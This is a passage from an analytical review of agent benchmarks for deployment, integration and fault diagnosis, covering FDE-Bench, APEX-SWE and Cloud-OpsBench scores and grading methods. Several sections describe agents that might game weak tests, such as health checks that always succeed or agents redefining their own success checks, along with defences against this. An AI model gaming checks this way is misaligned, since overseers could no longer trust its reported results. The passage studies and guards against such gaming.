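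The average scores are more informative. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 14 systems in the main comparison averaged 0.642 for putting controls in the right place and 0.543 for making them work. Thirteen of the 14 scored lower on behaviour than on placement. Grok 4.6 had the best combined score, 0.553, while Claude Fable 5 scored 0.533 and GPT-6 Astra 0.460. These results support FullStack-Bench's finding that a page can look more complete than it is, and extend it to current models. They don't show that the backend was at fault, because VISTA checks only the page, and a button can fail because of a mistake in the frontend alone.

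VISTA's mobile tasks provide a clearer example of a fault between containers, one that no test of the application's source code would catch. In 2.9% of the applications whose backends the evaluator tested, the Compose file gave the database an empty directory instead of the file that should have created its tables. The shop's `seed.sql` line could fail in the same way, because if the path is wrong, Docker can create an empty directory with that name, and the database never receives its data.

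### Adding services to an application

The results by application type in *Vibe Code Bench* come closest to showing what happens when an application needs more services. Every application uses Supabase, which provides a database and user accounts. Of the 50 applications in the test set, 13 must also send email, take payments through a simulated version of Stripe, or both. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 71% of the browser tests on the 37 applications without these extra services and about 35% on the 13 with them. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 64% and about 40%, respectively.

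The researchers conclude that external services substantially increase difficulty, and some of the work they describe is needed only when services communicate. For instance, Stripe may confirm a payment some time after the customer clicks, and the application then has to update its own records. But an application that takes payments is probably bigger than a habit tracker, so the 36-point gap for GPT-5.3-Codex combines both effects. A matched pair of tasks would separate these effects by having the agent build the same shop twice, once with Stripe and once with a payment function inside the backend that follows the same rules.

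## FDE-Bench: single images, Compose stacks and Kubernetes under the same rules

*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, September 2026) avoids part of Vibe Code Bench's problem with application size by keeping the application code fixed. The agent writes or repairs only the files that build the application, connect its services and monitor them. Of the 136 tasks, 37 use a single Docker image, 43 a Compose stack and 56 Kubernetes. All use the same harness and grading procedure, so the benchmark is the closest thing to a comparison across container counts.

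FDE stands for forward-deployed engineering, the job of getting software running for a particular customer. FDE-Bench uses applications written for the benchmark that imitate common designs such as web APIs, caches and databases. In the 66 "greenfield" tasks, the agent starts from source code and a specification and must write the missing deployment files. The other 70 are repair tasks, each a working deployment deliberately broken with a fault modelled on a real incident. In one, the key for a password has been renamed, so the API never becomes ready.

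The agent has four tools: a shell, a file reader, a file writer and a command to submit. Most tasks allow 40 tool calls, and all have a time limit of 20 to 35 minutes.

### The depot-inventory task

In one greenfield task, depot workers use tablets to look up and add parts. The system has three services: an API that the tablets call, a database that holds the parts catalogue, and Prometheus, a monitoring program that regularly collects measurements from other services and answers queries about them.

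The specification covers only what a customer could observe, so the agent has to decide on the base images, the way the password reaches each service, the timing of health checks and the monitoring settings. The tests are hidden, so the last column below gives tests that would follow from the specification.

| Requirement | What the agent has to arrange | A matching test |
|---|---|---|
| The API answers on port 18400 and Prometheus on port 18132 | Images that build from source, and published ports | Build and start everything, then call both ports |
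| `/ready` returns 200, or 503 while the catalogue is unavailable | A database with its tables in place before requests arrive | Call `/ready` with the database running, then with it stopped |
| A part added through the API is readable and really in the catalogue | A working connection from the API to the database | Add a newly generated part, then look for it in both places |
| Parts survive the replacement of a container | Storage outside the container | Add a part, replace the container, and read the part again |
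| The database refuses a wrong password | Delivery of the issued password without storing it in plain text | Try to connect with a different password |
| Prometheus can report how many requests the API has received | The API's address in the monitoring settings | Send some requests and query the counter |

Several of these requirements depend on the contract between services. For example, Prometheus would normally reach the API at `api:8000` inside the Compose network. If the agent writes `localhost:8000` instead, Prometheus queries its own container and collects nothing, while the tablets continue to work.

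### Rebuilding the system before testing it

FDE-Bench never tests the system that the agent leaves running. Ding and colleagues use a procedure called replay grading:

1. The harness collects only the kinds of file that the task declares in advance, such as Dockerfiles, Compose files and monitoring settings.
2. It destroys everything the agent had running.
3. It copies the collected files over a clean version of the project, then builds and starts the system in a new sandbox.
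4. It runs the hidden tests on this new system.

Suppose an agent on the depot task notices that the catalogue has no tables and creates them by running a command in the live database. The API then works for the rest of the session. But none of the collected files contains that command, so the rebuilt database has no tables and the attempt fails. Any edits to the application code are lost in the same way. The agent can read about the rebuild in the ticket, so if it fixes only the running system, it has ignored a stated condition.

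Replay grading prevents leftover processes and manual fixes from affecting the result, but it also limits what the benchmark can measure. The agent can freely stop and restart its own copy of the system because nobody is using it, whereas Incident-Arena tests repairs under continuing traffic.

The rebuild can also add requirements the agent doesn't know about. In one monitoring task, the grader builds the agent's image and then pulls it from a registry, a step not mentioned in the ticket. Claude Sonnet 5 failed at that step, but the other six models got past it and three solved the task, so Ding and colleagues kept it in the results.

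### Four layers of tests

The tests form four layers. The build layer checks that the images build and meet any stated limits. The readiness layer checks that every service reports that it is ready and stays ready for a set period without repeated restarts. The behaviour layer sends requests and follows data between services. In tasks with alerts, it also checks that the alert fires after an injected fault and stays silent when the system is healthy. The conformance layer checks the remaining rules, such as how many copies of a service must run, how large an image may be, and the ban on plain-text passwords.

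Each attempt receives a partial score as well as a verdict:

score = 0.25 × (b + b·r + b·r·e + b·r·c)

Here b, r, e and c stand for build, readiness, behaviour and conformance. Each is 1 if the attempt passes every test in that layer and 0 otherwise. An attempt that builds, becomes ready and conforms but gives one wrong response scores 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 1) = 0.75. If the build fails, the whole score is 0. The pass rates below count a task as solved only if the attempt scores 1.

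### The release gate

Weak tests can pass an agent that does nothing useful. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a case in which an agent that returned nothing was counted as successful, although it could neither look up information nor interpret the ticket rules it was meant to apply.

Before releasing a task, Ding and colleagues therefore run four submissions through the grader. The reference solution has to pass, and the other three have to fail:

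- the original project with no changes
- deployment files that a program generates from the specification without opening the source code
- a minimal server that answers on the right port but doesn't contain the application

The second of these exposed a serious fault in an early version. Of 61 constants in the hidden tests, 58 appeared word for word in the specifications, and the program that copied from the specification solved the pilot tasks. Ding and colleagues discarded those results and rewrote the files that agents can see. They also wrote a second working solution for each task to make sure the tests didn't depend on one implementation. They have records of these solutions passing on 132 of the 136 tasks.

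None of the three empty submissions solves any released task, but the minimal server scores 0.50 on 100 of the tasks because it builds, starts and returns a ready status without the customer's application. A submission can therefore pass the readiness layer without being able to answer requests correctly. Ding and colleagues confirmed this with a health check that always returns success, which passed the readiness layer but failed later tests.

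An agent that writes its own health checks could fool itself in the same way. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to deploy the application and another to turn a person's description of a healthy system into checks. The agent that later repairs incidents can't redefine those checks to declare success too early.

### Results for seven models

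Each model attempted every task once. Gemini 3.6 Flash solved the most, 102 of 136, but its lead over Claude Sonnet 5 could easily be due to chance.

| Model | All tasks | Containerization | Orchestration | Monitoring | Greenfield | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75.0% | 73.5% | 72.9% | 82.4% | 62.1% | 87.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.8% | 77.6% | 68.8% | 79.4% | 57.6% | 87.1% |
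| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69.9% | 69.4% | 64.6% | 79.4% | 59.1% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.9% | 67.3% | 68.8% | 76.5% | 50.0% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.2% | 71.4% | 58.3% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.2% | 61.2% | 60.4% | 73.5% | 51.5% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52.9% | 49.0% | 62.5% | 50.0% | 36.4% | 68.6% |
| Average | 67.1% | 67.1% | 65.2% | 73.1% | 51.3% | 82.0% |

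Containerization (49 tasks) means building images and, in some tasks, connecting several containers. Orchestration (48) means configuring what Kubernetes or Compose runs and how the services reach each other. Monitoring (34) covers health checks, measurements, alerts and logs. The remaining five tasks, including the depot, combine all three and count only toward the overall, greenfield and repair rates.

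The models failed 313 of their 952 attempts. The first layer to fail was the build in 52 attempts, readiness in 110, behaviour in 97 and conformance in 54. Readiness failures were the largest group, consistent with Ding and colleagues' prediction that systems would most often build but not run. But fewer attempts reach each successive layer. Readiness failed in 12.2% of the 900 attempts that built, and behaviour failed in 12.3% of the 790 that became ready, so getting the system to run correctly was about as hard as getting it to start.

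The limit on tool calls may have caused some of the failures. In 103 of the 313 failures, the agent ran out of calls or time, and 38 of those had already produced a system that built and became ready. The limit affected models unequally. GPT-5.6 Terra typically used nine calls, while DeepSeek V4 Pro used 35 and reached a limit in 53 of its 136 attempts. More calls might not have made the failed attempts pass, however. Another 123 attempts passed even though the agent was cut off before submitting.

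The gap between greenfield and repair tasks is much larger than any gap between kinds of work. Every model scored 21 to 46 points higher on repair tasks. In these tasks, most of the configuration is already correct, and the untouched project scores 0.42 on average, compared with almost zero for greenfield tasks. The two groups use different tasks, so the gap of about 31 points doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the extra work greenfield tasks require. Still, it suggests that how much the agent has to write matters more than whether the result runs on Docker or Kubernetes.

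### Do more containers make the tasks harder?

Ding and colleagues do not report separate pass rates for single images, Compose and Kubernetes. The closest substitutes are the pass rates for each kind of work. Going by the task names, 46 of the 48 orchestration tasks use Kubernetes. Most containerization tasks involve one image, though 13 of the 49 involve several containers.

Orchestration tasks averaged 65.2% and containerization tasks 67.1%. With fewer than 50 tasks in each group, chance could easily produce a two-point difference. The size of the difference also depends on the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which scored 13 points higher on orchestration. Without that model, containerization leads by about four points.

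Monitoring had the highest average, although most of its tasks probably use Compose. Ding and colleagues had expected it to be the hardest, since an alert has to fire during a fault and stay silent otherwise. Repairs make up 62% of the monitoring tasks and about half of the tasks in the other two groups. If pass rates depended only on whether a task was greenfield or repair, monitoring would average about 70%, orchestration 67% and containerization 66%. The larger share of repairs therefore accounts for perhaps half of monitoring's lead.

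The ten tasks that no model solved are harder to reconcile with the idea that more containers mean more difficulty. All ten are greenfield tasks, of which seven use a single image, three use Kubernetes and none uses Compose. Judging by the names and descriptions, about 18 of the 66 greenfield tasks use a single image, so a random selection of ten would include only two or three of them. Ding and colleagues report that the agents chose a wrong base image, pinned a dependency to the wrong version or broke a rule about what the image may contain, and did not recover within their limits, so strict requirements can make a task hard even when it has only one container.

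But the nearly equal averages are weak evidence of equal difficulty. Without the tasks that nobody solved, the average pass rate rises to 78% for containerization but only to 68% for orchestration, so the typical containerization task may have been easier, with a few very hard ones pulling the average down. This calculation removes tasks because of their results, so it can't establish that Kubernetes adds ten points of difficulty.

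A more basic problem is that these groups don't sort tasks by container count. Kubernetes can run a single service, and only ten of the 48 orchestration tasks belong to the family about connecting several services, so a Kubernetes task can have fewer application services than a Compose task. The goals also differ between groups, such as smaller images in one and correct alerts in another. Writing a Dockerfile is a different job from writing a Kubernetes configuration, even for the applications that seem to recur. For example, the task names include an inventory API both as an image to build and as a service to deploy on Kubernetes.

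A faulty test may also have affected the Kubernetes results. The test, which was shared across tasks, checked for a single workload (a set of containers that Kubernetes manages together), although the specifications of 28 tasks didn't require this. Ding and colleagues corrected the problem for 27 of them but reran the models on only three Kubernetes tasks, so some of the recorded failures could still be due to the faulty test.

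Single runs add further uncertainty. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that a model's score on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. FDE-Bench has about a quarter as many tasks, so its scores should vary more. Deployments also depend on timing and on how busy the host machine is. Two submissions in the release gate failed when the host ran short of memory and passed when it was idle. Some of the models' attempts also shared a host with other work.

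### The unsolved tasks and a stronger model

*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) argues that when no model passes a task, builders should check for unclear instructions, broken reference solutions, unreliable environments and faulty tests before treating the task as difficult. In FDE-Bench, the reference solution passes all ten unsolved tasks, so each one can be solved, but the instructions may still be too unclear for a model to find the solution.

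Claude Opus 5's results are better evidence. In separate runs in July, it solved four of the ten tasks, two with a single image and two on Kubernetes. There is no record of it attempting the other six, so the number a strong agent would fail may be well below ten.

Across all its valid runs, Opus 5 solved 14 of 15 tasks, failing only the monitoring task with the undisclosed registry step. These runs used earlier versions of selected tasks, so the result isn't comparable with the 75.0% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The two Kubernetes successes are less certain than the others because they came before Ding and colleagues fixed a fault that crashed those tasks' tests.

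Ding and colleagues also gave 25 tasks to a junior engineer, who directed Claude Sonnet 5 through Claude Code and solved 23. The same model had solved 18 on its own in the benchmark's simpler harness. One of the engineer's successes was a single-image task that all seven models failed on their own and Opus 5 solved. The five-task gap could be chance, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the engineer's help from that of the different harness.

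### Five tasks that combine everything

The depot task is one of five in which the agent has to build the images, connect the services and set up monitoring. The published counts imply that the seven models passed 16 of their 35 attempts at these tasks (46%), and that four models solved the depot task. The seven models passed 52% of their attempts at the other greenfield tasks.

If success on the three kinds of work were independent, multiplying their average rates would give an expected rate on combined tasks of 0.671 × 0.652 × 0.731, or about 32%. The models did better than that, and those averages include the easier repair tasks, so a baseline from greenfield tasks alone would probably be lower. But the three kinds of work overlap, since a monitoring task, for example, already requires a system that builds and starts. The comparison shows no sign of an extra penalty for joining the parts,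 but five combined tasks are too few to rule one out.

The one combined task that no model solved has five services on Kubernetes and requires a database migration (a scripted change to the database's structure) that is safe to run more than once. Five of the seven attempts failed at readiness. We would expect this kind of failure if the claim about multi-service work is right, but the migration requirement and the amount of configuration may have mattered as much as the number of services. Opus 5 has no recorded attempt at this task.

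### Comparison with SWE-bench Verified

FDE-Bench also bears on reading (c), that single-codebase scores are a poor guide to other work. Vals AI (2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, gives September scores for models with the same seven names, all in mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | FDE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.4% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.0% | 63.2% |
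| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.8% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.6% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 75.0% | 52.9% |

The two best models on FDE-Bench tie for fifth place on SWE-bench Verified. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks is about 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. This is a very rough estimate because it covers only seven models, and the margins of error of the top six on FDE-Bench overlap.

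The DeepSeek rows are especially uncertain because Ding and colleagues did not record which versions they ran. Vals AI tested versions from July 31 and August 13 and also lists a model named only "DeepSeek V4" at 77.4%. The reversal doesn't depend on DeepSeek, because GPT-5.6 Luna is 13 points ahead of Gemini 3.6 Flash on SWE-bench Verified and 12 points behind it on FDE-Bench.

Claude Opus 5, by contrast, did well on both benchmarks, leading SWE-bench Verified with 97.0% and solving nearly all of its selected FDE-Bench tasks. The differences among the other models may come from the harness and the limit on tool calls as well as the tasks themselves. Because 37 of the FDE-Bench tasks involve only one image, comparing the two benchmarks contrasts editing code with deploying it, rather than one service with several.

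## APEX-SWE: connecting services and debugging them from logs

Agents in APEX-SWE write or repair code in an environment with several running services, whereas agents in FDE-Bench configure a system without changing its application code. APEX-SWE has 100 integration tasks, in which the agent moves data between business applications and cloud services, and 100 observability tasks, in which it fixes a fault using logs, dashboards and team messages. *APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) argues that single-repository bug fixing misses most of what engineers do, citing an industry estimate that developers spend only 16% of their time writing application code.

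Mercor and Cognition released the benchmark in January 2026, and both have a commercial interest in it. Mercor sells evaluations, training data and training environments to AI labs, and says in *Frontier data for frontier AI* that the top five labs are among its users. Low scores on a Mercor benchmark help advertise those products. Cognition makes coding agents, and its staff reviewed some of the tasks, according to *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Software Engineering* (Hiremath, Kottamasu and colleagues, 2026). One of Cognition's models is also among the eleven in the paper.

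### Integration: eight possible services

Every integration task includes two services, and most add some of another six:

| Service | Purpose | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | Database | 100% |
| Plane | Project and issue tracker | 100% |
| LocalStack | Local imitation of Amazon's cloud services | 56% |
| EspoCRM | Customer records | 35% |
| MailHog | Catches outgoing email for testing | 33% |
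| Mattermost | Team chat | 32% |
| Medusa | Online shop backend | 31% |
| Zammad | Support tickets | 26% |

These shares add up to an average of about four services per task. The agent has a command line, file tools and MCP servers for services such as Plane and Medusa. It works until it declares the task complete or an hour has passed. The services use different kinds of login, from a username and password in EspoCRM to signed tokens in Medusa, and the agent's code must read these credentials from the environment. The hidden tests then call the services' APIs to check the result.

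In one task, the agent has to fetch the completed issues from Plane, write a report on them as a JSON file and upload it to S3, the file storage that LocalStack imitates. It needs the right workspace name and login for Plane, and separate credentials for S3.

GPT-5.1 Codex bypassed the MCP tools, which would have logged in automatically, and wrote its own HTTP requests. It spent more than 60% of its 83 turns on refused requests, wrong workspace names and empty responses. It finally produced a script that reported "0 completed issues", and all six tests failed. An invented script shows how a refused request can lead to such a report:

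```python
response = requests.get(f"{PLANE_URL}/workspaces/{name}/issues", headers=login)
issues = response.json() if response.ok else []
report = {"completed_issues": len(issues)}
```

If Plane rejects the request, the script continues with an empty list, just as the shop's API turned a database error into an empty products page.

### Observability: one codebase surrounded by evidence

For the observability tasks, Mercor's engineers started from GitHub issues and the pull requests that resolved them. They kept only patches with at least 100 lines across three or more files. Each task runs five services: the agent's workspace, Promtail to collect logs, Loki to store them, Grafana to display them, and Plane or Mattermost for tickets and chat.

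The agent receives a summary of the user's problem and a file describing relevant functions in the repository, but no failing test. It searches the logs, tickets and chat for the cause, then edits the code. The evaluator runs hidden fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, as in SWE-bench.

In one task, Claude Opus 4.5 began with a broad log query and narrowed it until only the relevant error remained. The queries below are invented, but the sizes come from its run:

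```
{app="server"}                               15,729 characters
{app="server"} |= "error"                     2,354 characters
{app="server"} |= "error" |= "timeout"          264 characters
```

On the same task, DeepSeek V3.2 made one unfiltered query that returned 16,515 characters and a warning that the output was truncated. Despite the warning, it edited files based on the incomplete data. A limit on tool output caused the truncation, since 16,515 characters is only about 4,000 tokens and the model's context window was 262,144. A harness with a higher limit might have prevented this mistake.

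These tasks use several containers, but the fault and the fix are in one repository. One of the repositories is a C++ library for infrared remote controls, not a service. There, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the code through 23 files before it found the cause. Engineers wrote the synthetic logs, mixing 10 to 20 lines of symptoms into 500 to 1,000 lines of normal activity. The extra containers therefore change how the agent learns about the bug, whereas Cloud-OpsBench and SREGym have agents look for a fault among many services.

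### Results for eleven models

Each model attempted every task three times. Pass@3 is the share of tasks that it solved at least once.

| Model | Integration, Pass@1 | Integration, Pass@3 | Observability, Pass@1 | Observability, Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.3% | 54% | 31.7% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.7% | 58% | 26.7% | 34% |
| Cognition SWE-1.6 Preview | 42.3% | 52% | 21.0% | 31% |
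| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.3% | 52% | 18.7% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 40.3% | 51% | 21.3% | 29% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.0% | 51% | 19.7% | 26% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 37.7% | 47% | 20.3% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.0% | 39% | 19.7% | 31% |
| Grok 4 | 36.3% | 49% | 5.7% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.7% | 20% | 20.0% | 22% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 18.3% | 28% | 4.0% | 9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, 40.5%. On average, the models solved 37% of the integration tasks but just 19% of the observability tasks, where only one codebase needs a change.

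Given three attempts at each integration task, Claude Opus 4.5 solved only 58% of them at least once. It failed the other 42 tasks every time, although the reference solutions show that they can be solved. If it had an independent 50.7% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would be expected to solve 88% at least once.

The 50 public tasks are easier than the 200 private ones. The models averaged 39.6% on the public tasks and 27.0% on the private ones, in what seems to be an earlier set of runs. Kottamasu and colleagues attribute the difference to sample size, but a gap this large would be unusual if the 50 tasks were a random sample.

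### What separated successful runs

Kottamasu and colleagues attribute success to "epistemic discipline", meaning that an agent separates what it has verified from what it has assumed and checks its assumptions before acting. In 95.0% of the successful integration runs, the agent queried the services for their available operations, and in 70.5% it read the environment's configuration files before writing any code. Agents that solved observability tasks read an average of 11.3 files before attempting a fix.

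The researchers used language models, with human oversight, to sort the failures by cause:

| Task type | Cause | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | Insufficient verification | 52% | Never ran a test script (20%), skipped the final check (16%), stalled (14%) |
| Integration | Misunderstood environment | 22% | Bypassed the MCP tools |
| Integration | Departed from the specification | 14% | Wrong email format |
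| Integration | Execution failure | 12% | Malformed tool calls |
| Observability | Poor handling of context | 38% | Ignored a truncation warning (15%), unfiltered log queries (14%), used only one source (6%) |
| Observability | Insufficient verification | 28% | Finished without checking (16%), ran out of turns (12%) |
| Observability | Infrastructure failure | 18% | Repeated tool errors (16%) |
| Observability | Execution failure | 16% | Import, compilation and syntax errors |

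The "insufficient verification" category includes runs in which the agent stalled or ran out of turns, even though it may have checked its work many times. Without those runs, the category falls from 52% to about 38% for integration and from 28% to 16% for observability.

It is also unclear how much the good habits contributed to success. Kottamasu and colleagues don't report how often agents queried the services or read the configuration in failed runs, so these habits could be almost as common among failures. Successful integration runs were shorter, averaging 45 turns against 60 for failed ones, but easier tasks would also produce that difference. A better test would give the same model the same tasks with and without a rule that it must check the final state before finishing.

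Even a check can miss a fault if it repeats the original mistake. In one integration task, GPT-5.2 Codex wrote a script that emailed an alert about products running low. The script found three such products when there were six, and passed five of the seven tests. An independent count would have exposed the error, but rerunning the script would have produced the same wrong number, much as the agent's own tests in Symbolicator repeated its misreading of the format.

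### One service against several

Kottamasu and colleagues report an average pass rate of 39.5% on the 53 APEX-SWE integration tasks that involve one service and 18.6% on the 47 that involve two or more. They conclude that multi-service tasks are substantially harder because agents must handle logins, data formats and errors for several APIs at once.

These figures work out to an average of 29.7% across all 100 tasks, but the eleven models averaged 36.8% in the main results. The figures may come from an earlier set of runs, since the paper also gives two different integration scores for Grok 4 (36.3% and 42%) and for Kimi K2 Instruct (18.3% and 21%). It is also unclear what "one service" means, because every environment contains at least PostgreSQL and Plane.

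Even if the figures are correct, the extra work could explain the gap. If agents succeed at connecting one service 39.5% of the time, they would succeed at two independent connections about 16% of the time (0.395 × 0.395), slightly below the observed 18.6%. The expected rate would be lower still for tasks with three or four services. This calculation is rough because it averages over models and over tasks of different difficulty, but it shows no sign of a penalty beyond the added work. The result supports reading (a), that agents score lower on multi-service tasks, but does not settle reading (b), that the boundary itself adds difficulty.

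### Interfaces, missing information and strict tests

Unfamiliar interfaces caused some failures, as in the Plane report. But a task with more services usually has more logins and data formats to learn, so the comparison by number of services can't separate the effect of having more services from the effect of unfamiliar interfaces. Running the same tasks with every service already logged in would show how much the logins contribute to the failures.

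The observability tasks could measure the effect of missing information, because each began as an ordinary GitHub issue. Giving agents the original issue text and the same repository, without the logs and chat, would produce a close single-codebase counterpart. Kottamasu and colleagues did not run this comparison, so the low scores could also come from the size of the patches. The codebase also seems to matter. With the same kinds of supporting services, the models averaged 24.0% on Python tasks and 11.3% on TypeScript tasks, but each language had only 25 tasks, so chance could account for part of the difference.

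All-or-nothing grading turns some nearly complete work into failures. In a task to send welcome emails to new contacts in EspoCRM, GPT-5.2 Codex sent seven emails and passed six of eight tests. It failed because the subject and body didn't follow the required template and the number of emails was wrong. These are mistakes if the instructions stated both requirements. Kimi K2 Instruct also completed only about a fifth of the integration tasks, but a language model that separately judged the quality of its work against written criteria gave it 75.0%. The pass rates of individual tests would show how often agents come close, but the paper gives them for only a few examples.

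### How far scores have moved

The best overall score has risen from 40.5% to 67.6%, which Claude Opus 5.5 holds on the leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is close behind with 66.4%, and the margins of error are about six points. Scores by task type, from Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for SWEs*, show that most of the improvement was in observability:

| Task type | Best score in the paper | Best score on the leaderboard |
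|---|---|---|
| Integration | 50.7% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 71.3% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Observability | 31.7% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 69.8% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The largest jump came in June, when Claude Fable 5 scored 65.5%, 20 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. It scored 69.7% on observability and 61.3% on integration. In *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), Mercor calls it the only model to score higher on observability than on integration, but DeepSeek V3.2 had also done so in the paper. Fable 5 averaged 10.4 parallel tool calls per run, while Opus 4.8 made none. Fable 5 also read only the lines it needed instead of whole files, which fits the paper's emphasis on targeted searches. Familiarity may also have helped, because the pull requests behind the observability tasks are public, although the tasks themselves are private.

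Some of the change in scores may not come from better models. Claude Opus 5's score has risen from 54.7% when it was first listed to 63.7% now, which a change in settings, harness or grading could explain. Mercor's leaderboard page describes grading by a language model with written criteria, whereas Kottamasu and colleagues used only tests for the pass rate. Labs can also buy training environments from Mercor, and training on similar tasks would probably raise scores.

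Mercor also runs SWE-bench Verified and an extended version with new tasks of its own. Its results allow a comparison for four models that also have APEX-SWE scores:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Extended version | APEX-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.5% | 82.0% | 63.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.9% | 78.7% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 67.3% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.5% | 63.3% | 45.3% |

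All four models score lower on APEX-SWE, which fits reading (a). Their scores are 30 to 43 points below those on the public SWE-bench Verified tasks but only 18 to 24 points below those on the extended version, so the older benchmark makes the difference look larger. Contrary to reading (c), scores on the extended version also predict APEX-SWE scores fairly well, and only Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 swap ranks. But these are only four models, all from one company, and the pattern depends on which APEX-SWE scores are used, because they have changed. If Opus 5 and Fable 5 kept the scores they received at launch, they would be 27 and 13 points below their scores on the extended version, and Fable 5 would rank first.

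## Cloud-OpsBench and SREGym: finding a fault among many services

In the APEX-SWE debugging tasks, the fault was always in one known repository. When a deployed system fails, someone first has to find out which service is responsible, which engineers call root-cause analysis. The symptom may appear in one service while the fault lies in another, as with the shop's empty products page. The evidence includes metrics (such as error rates and memory use), logs and traces.

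Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, describe an incident in an online shop where four services call one another in a chain:

```
frontend-proxy        errors on customers' requests
  └ frontend          errors from cart
      └ cart          error rate rises from 1.7% to 32.5%
                      log: "Connection refused (inventory:9090)"
          └ inventory no errors, but no requests either
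```

Kubernetes runs containers in units called pods. Its routing rule for `inventory` matched no pods, so calls from `cart` failed. An agent that starts from the customers' errors has to trace them to `cart`, read its log, and realise that the service at fault is `inventory`, which shows no errors. The only sign at `inventory` is that its traffic fell from about 1,450 requests a minute to none.

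### Recorded incidents in two applications

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 754 incidents covering 57 types of fault, from wrong database passwords to memory leaks. The incidents come from two demonstration applications, a shop with 11 services (OnlineBoutique) and a booking system with 41 services plus databases (TrainTicket).

For each incident, the researchers injected a fault into a live Kubernetes cluster and confirmed that it caused the intended failure. They then ran 12 diagnostic tools across the system and stored the responses, an average of 599 per incident for OnlineBoutique and 1,708 for TrainTicket. The agent queries these stored responses, so every agent sees the same evidence, whereas in a live system the same fault can be mild in one run and severe in the next. However, the agent can't change the system, so the benchmark tests diagnosis but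 not repair.

In one TrainTicket incident, payments fail. The agent can look up which services `ts-payment-service` depends on, find `ts-order-service` among them, and read in that service's logs that the database cannot save data because it is in read-only mode. The agent then has to name the faulty component and the type of fault, choosing each from a list of allowed answers. Joint accuracy is the share of incidents in which the agent gets both right.

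### Does a larger application make faults harder to find?

GLM-5.1 had the highest joint accuracy on OnlineBoutique, at 0.78, but scored only 0.53 on TrainTicket. GPT-5 had the highest on TrainTicket, at 0.68, and scored the same on OnlineBoutique. Across all eleven models, most of them from 2025, the average was 0.59 on OnlineBoutique and 0.49 on TrainTicket.

Before testing any models, Wang and colleagues rated each category of fault as easy, medium or hard. The averages by difficulty below are calculated from the paper's scores for each model and do not appear in the paper itself.

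| Faults | GPT-5, OnlineBoutique | GPT-5, TrainTicket | Average, OnlineBoutique | Average, TrainTicket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Medium | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Hard | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| All | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

The gap is widest for the hard faults, but these differ in kind between the two applications. OnlineBoutique's include bugs in source code that the agent can read, while TrainTicket's are slowdowns and network problems that a testing tool injects from outside, leaving no explicit clues. The drop to 0.06 therefore can't be attributed to the number of services. On easy and medium faults, the average fell by 10 and 7 points, which may be partly due to the application's size, but GPT-5 showed no such drop.

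The gap also depends on the harness. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in five harnesses and allowed it more tool calls. In a simple loop, its accuracy was 26 points lower on TrainTicket than on OnlineBoutique. The gap was 19 points in Codex and 14 points in a harness with a separate planning step.

How the services depend on one another may matter more than how many there are. Many TrainTicket services share a database, so one fault there can produce errors in several services at once. Qwen3.5-Plus identified the type of fault in 79% of TrainTicket incidents but the faulty component in only 67%. On OnlineBoutique, every model identified the faulty component more often than the type of fault.

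Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *Beyond Fault Localization* by varying the distance between fault and symptom within one application. They mapped the route of each fault in 500 TrainTicket incidents, from its source to the service that raised the alarm, then ran two models in ThinkDepth.ai, a general research harness. Qwen3.5-Plus named the right service in 85.5% of incidents at distance 2 but only 57.1% at distance 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.2% and 85.7% at the same distances, and 90.0% overall. The published percentages imply that only 21 incidents were at distance 5, and the agent didn't have to identify the type of fault. Still, Sonnet's result shows that a strong model can usually find the right service among 41.

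Bi and colleagues' results are also mixed. They drew 90 incidents from eight public datasets and calculated how many possible answers a random guesser would effectively face in each. With Codex as the harness, accuracy was 81.5% on the dataset with the fewest possible answers (15), and 65.5% and 52.8% on two datasets with 61. It was 96.7% on a dataset with 347, but that dataset contributed only five incidents. The datasets also differ in their faults and in whether the answer is a service, a pod or a machine. A proper test of size would inject the same faults into the same application before and after adding unrelated services.

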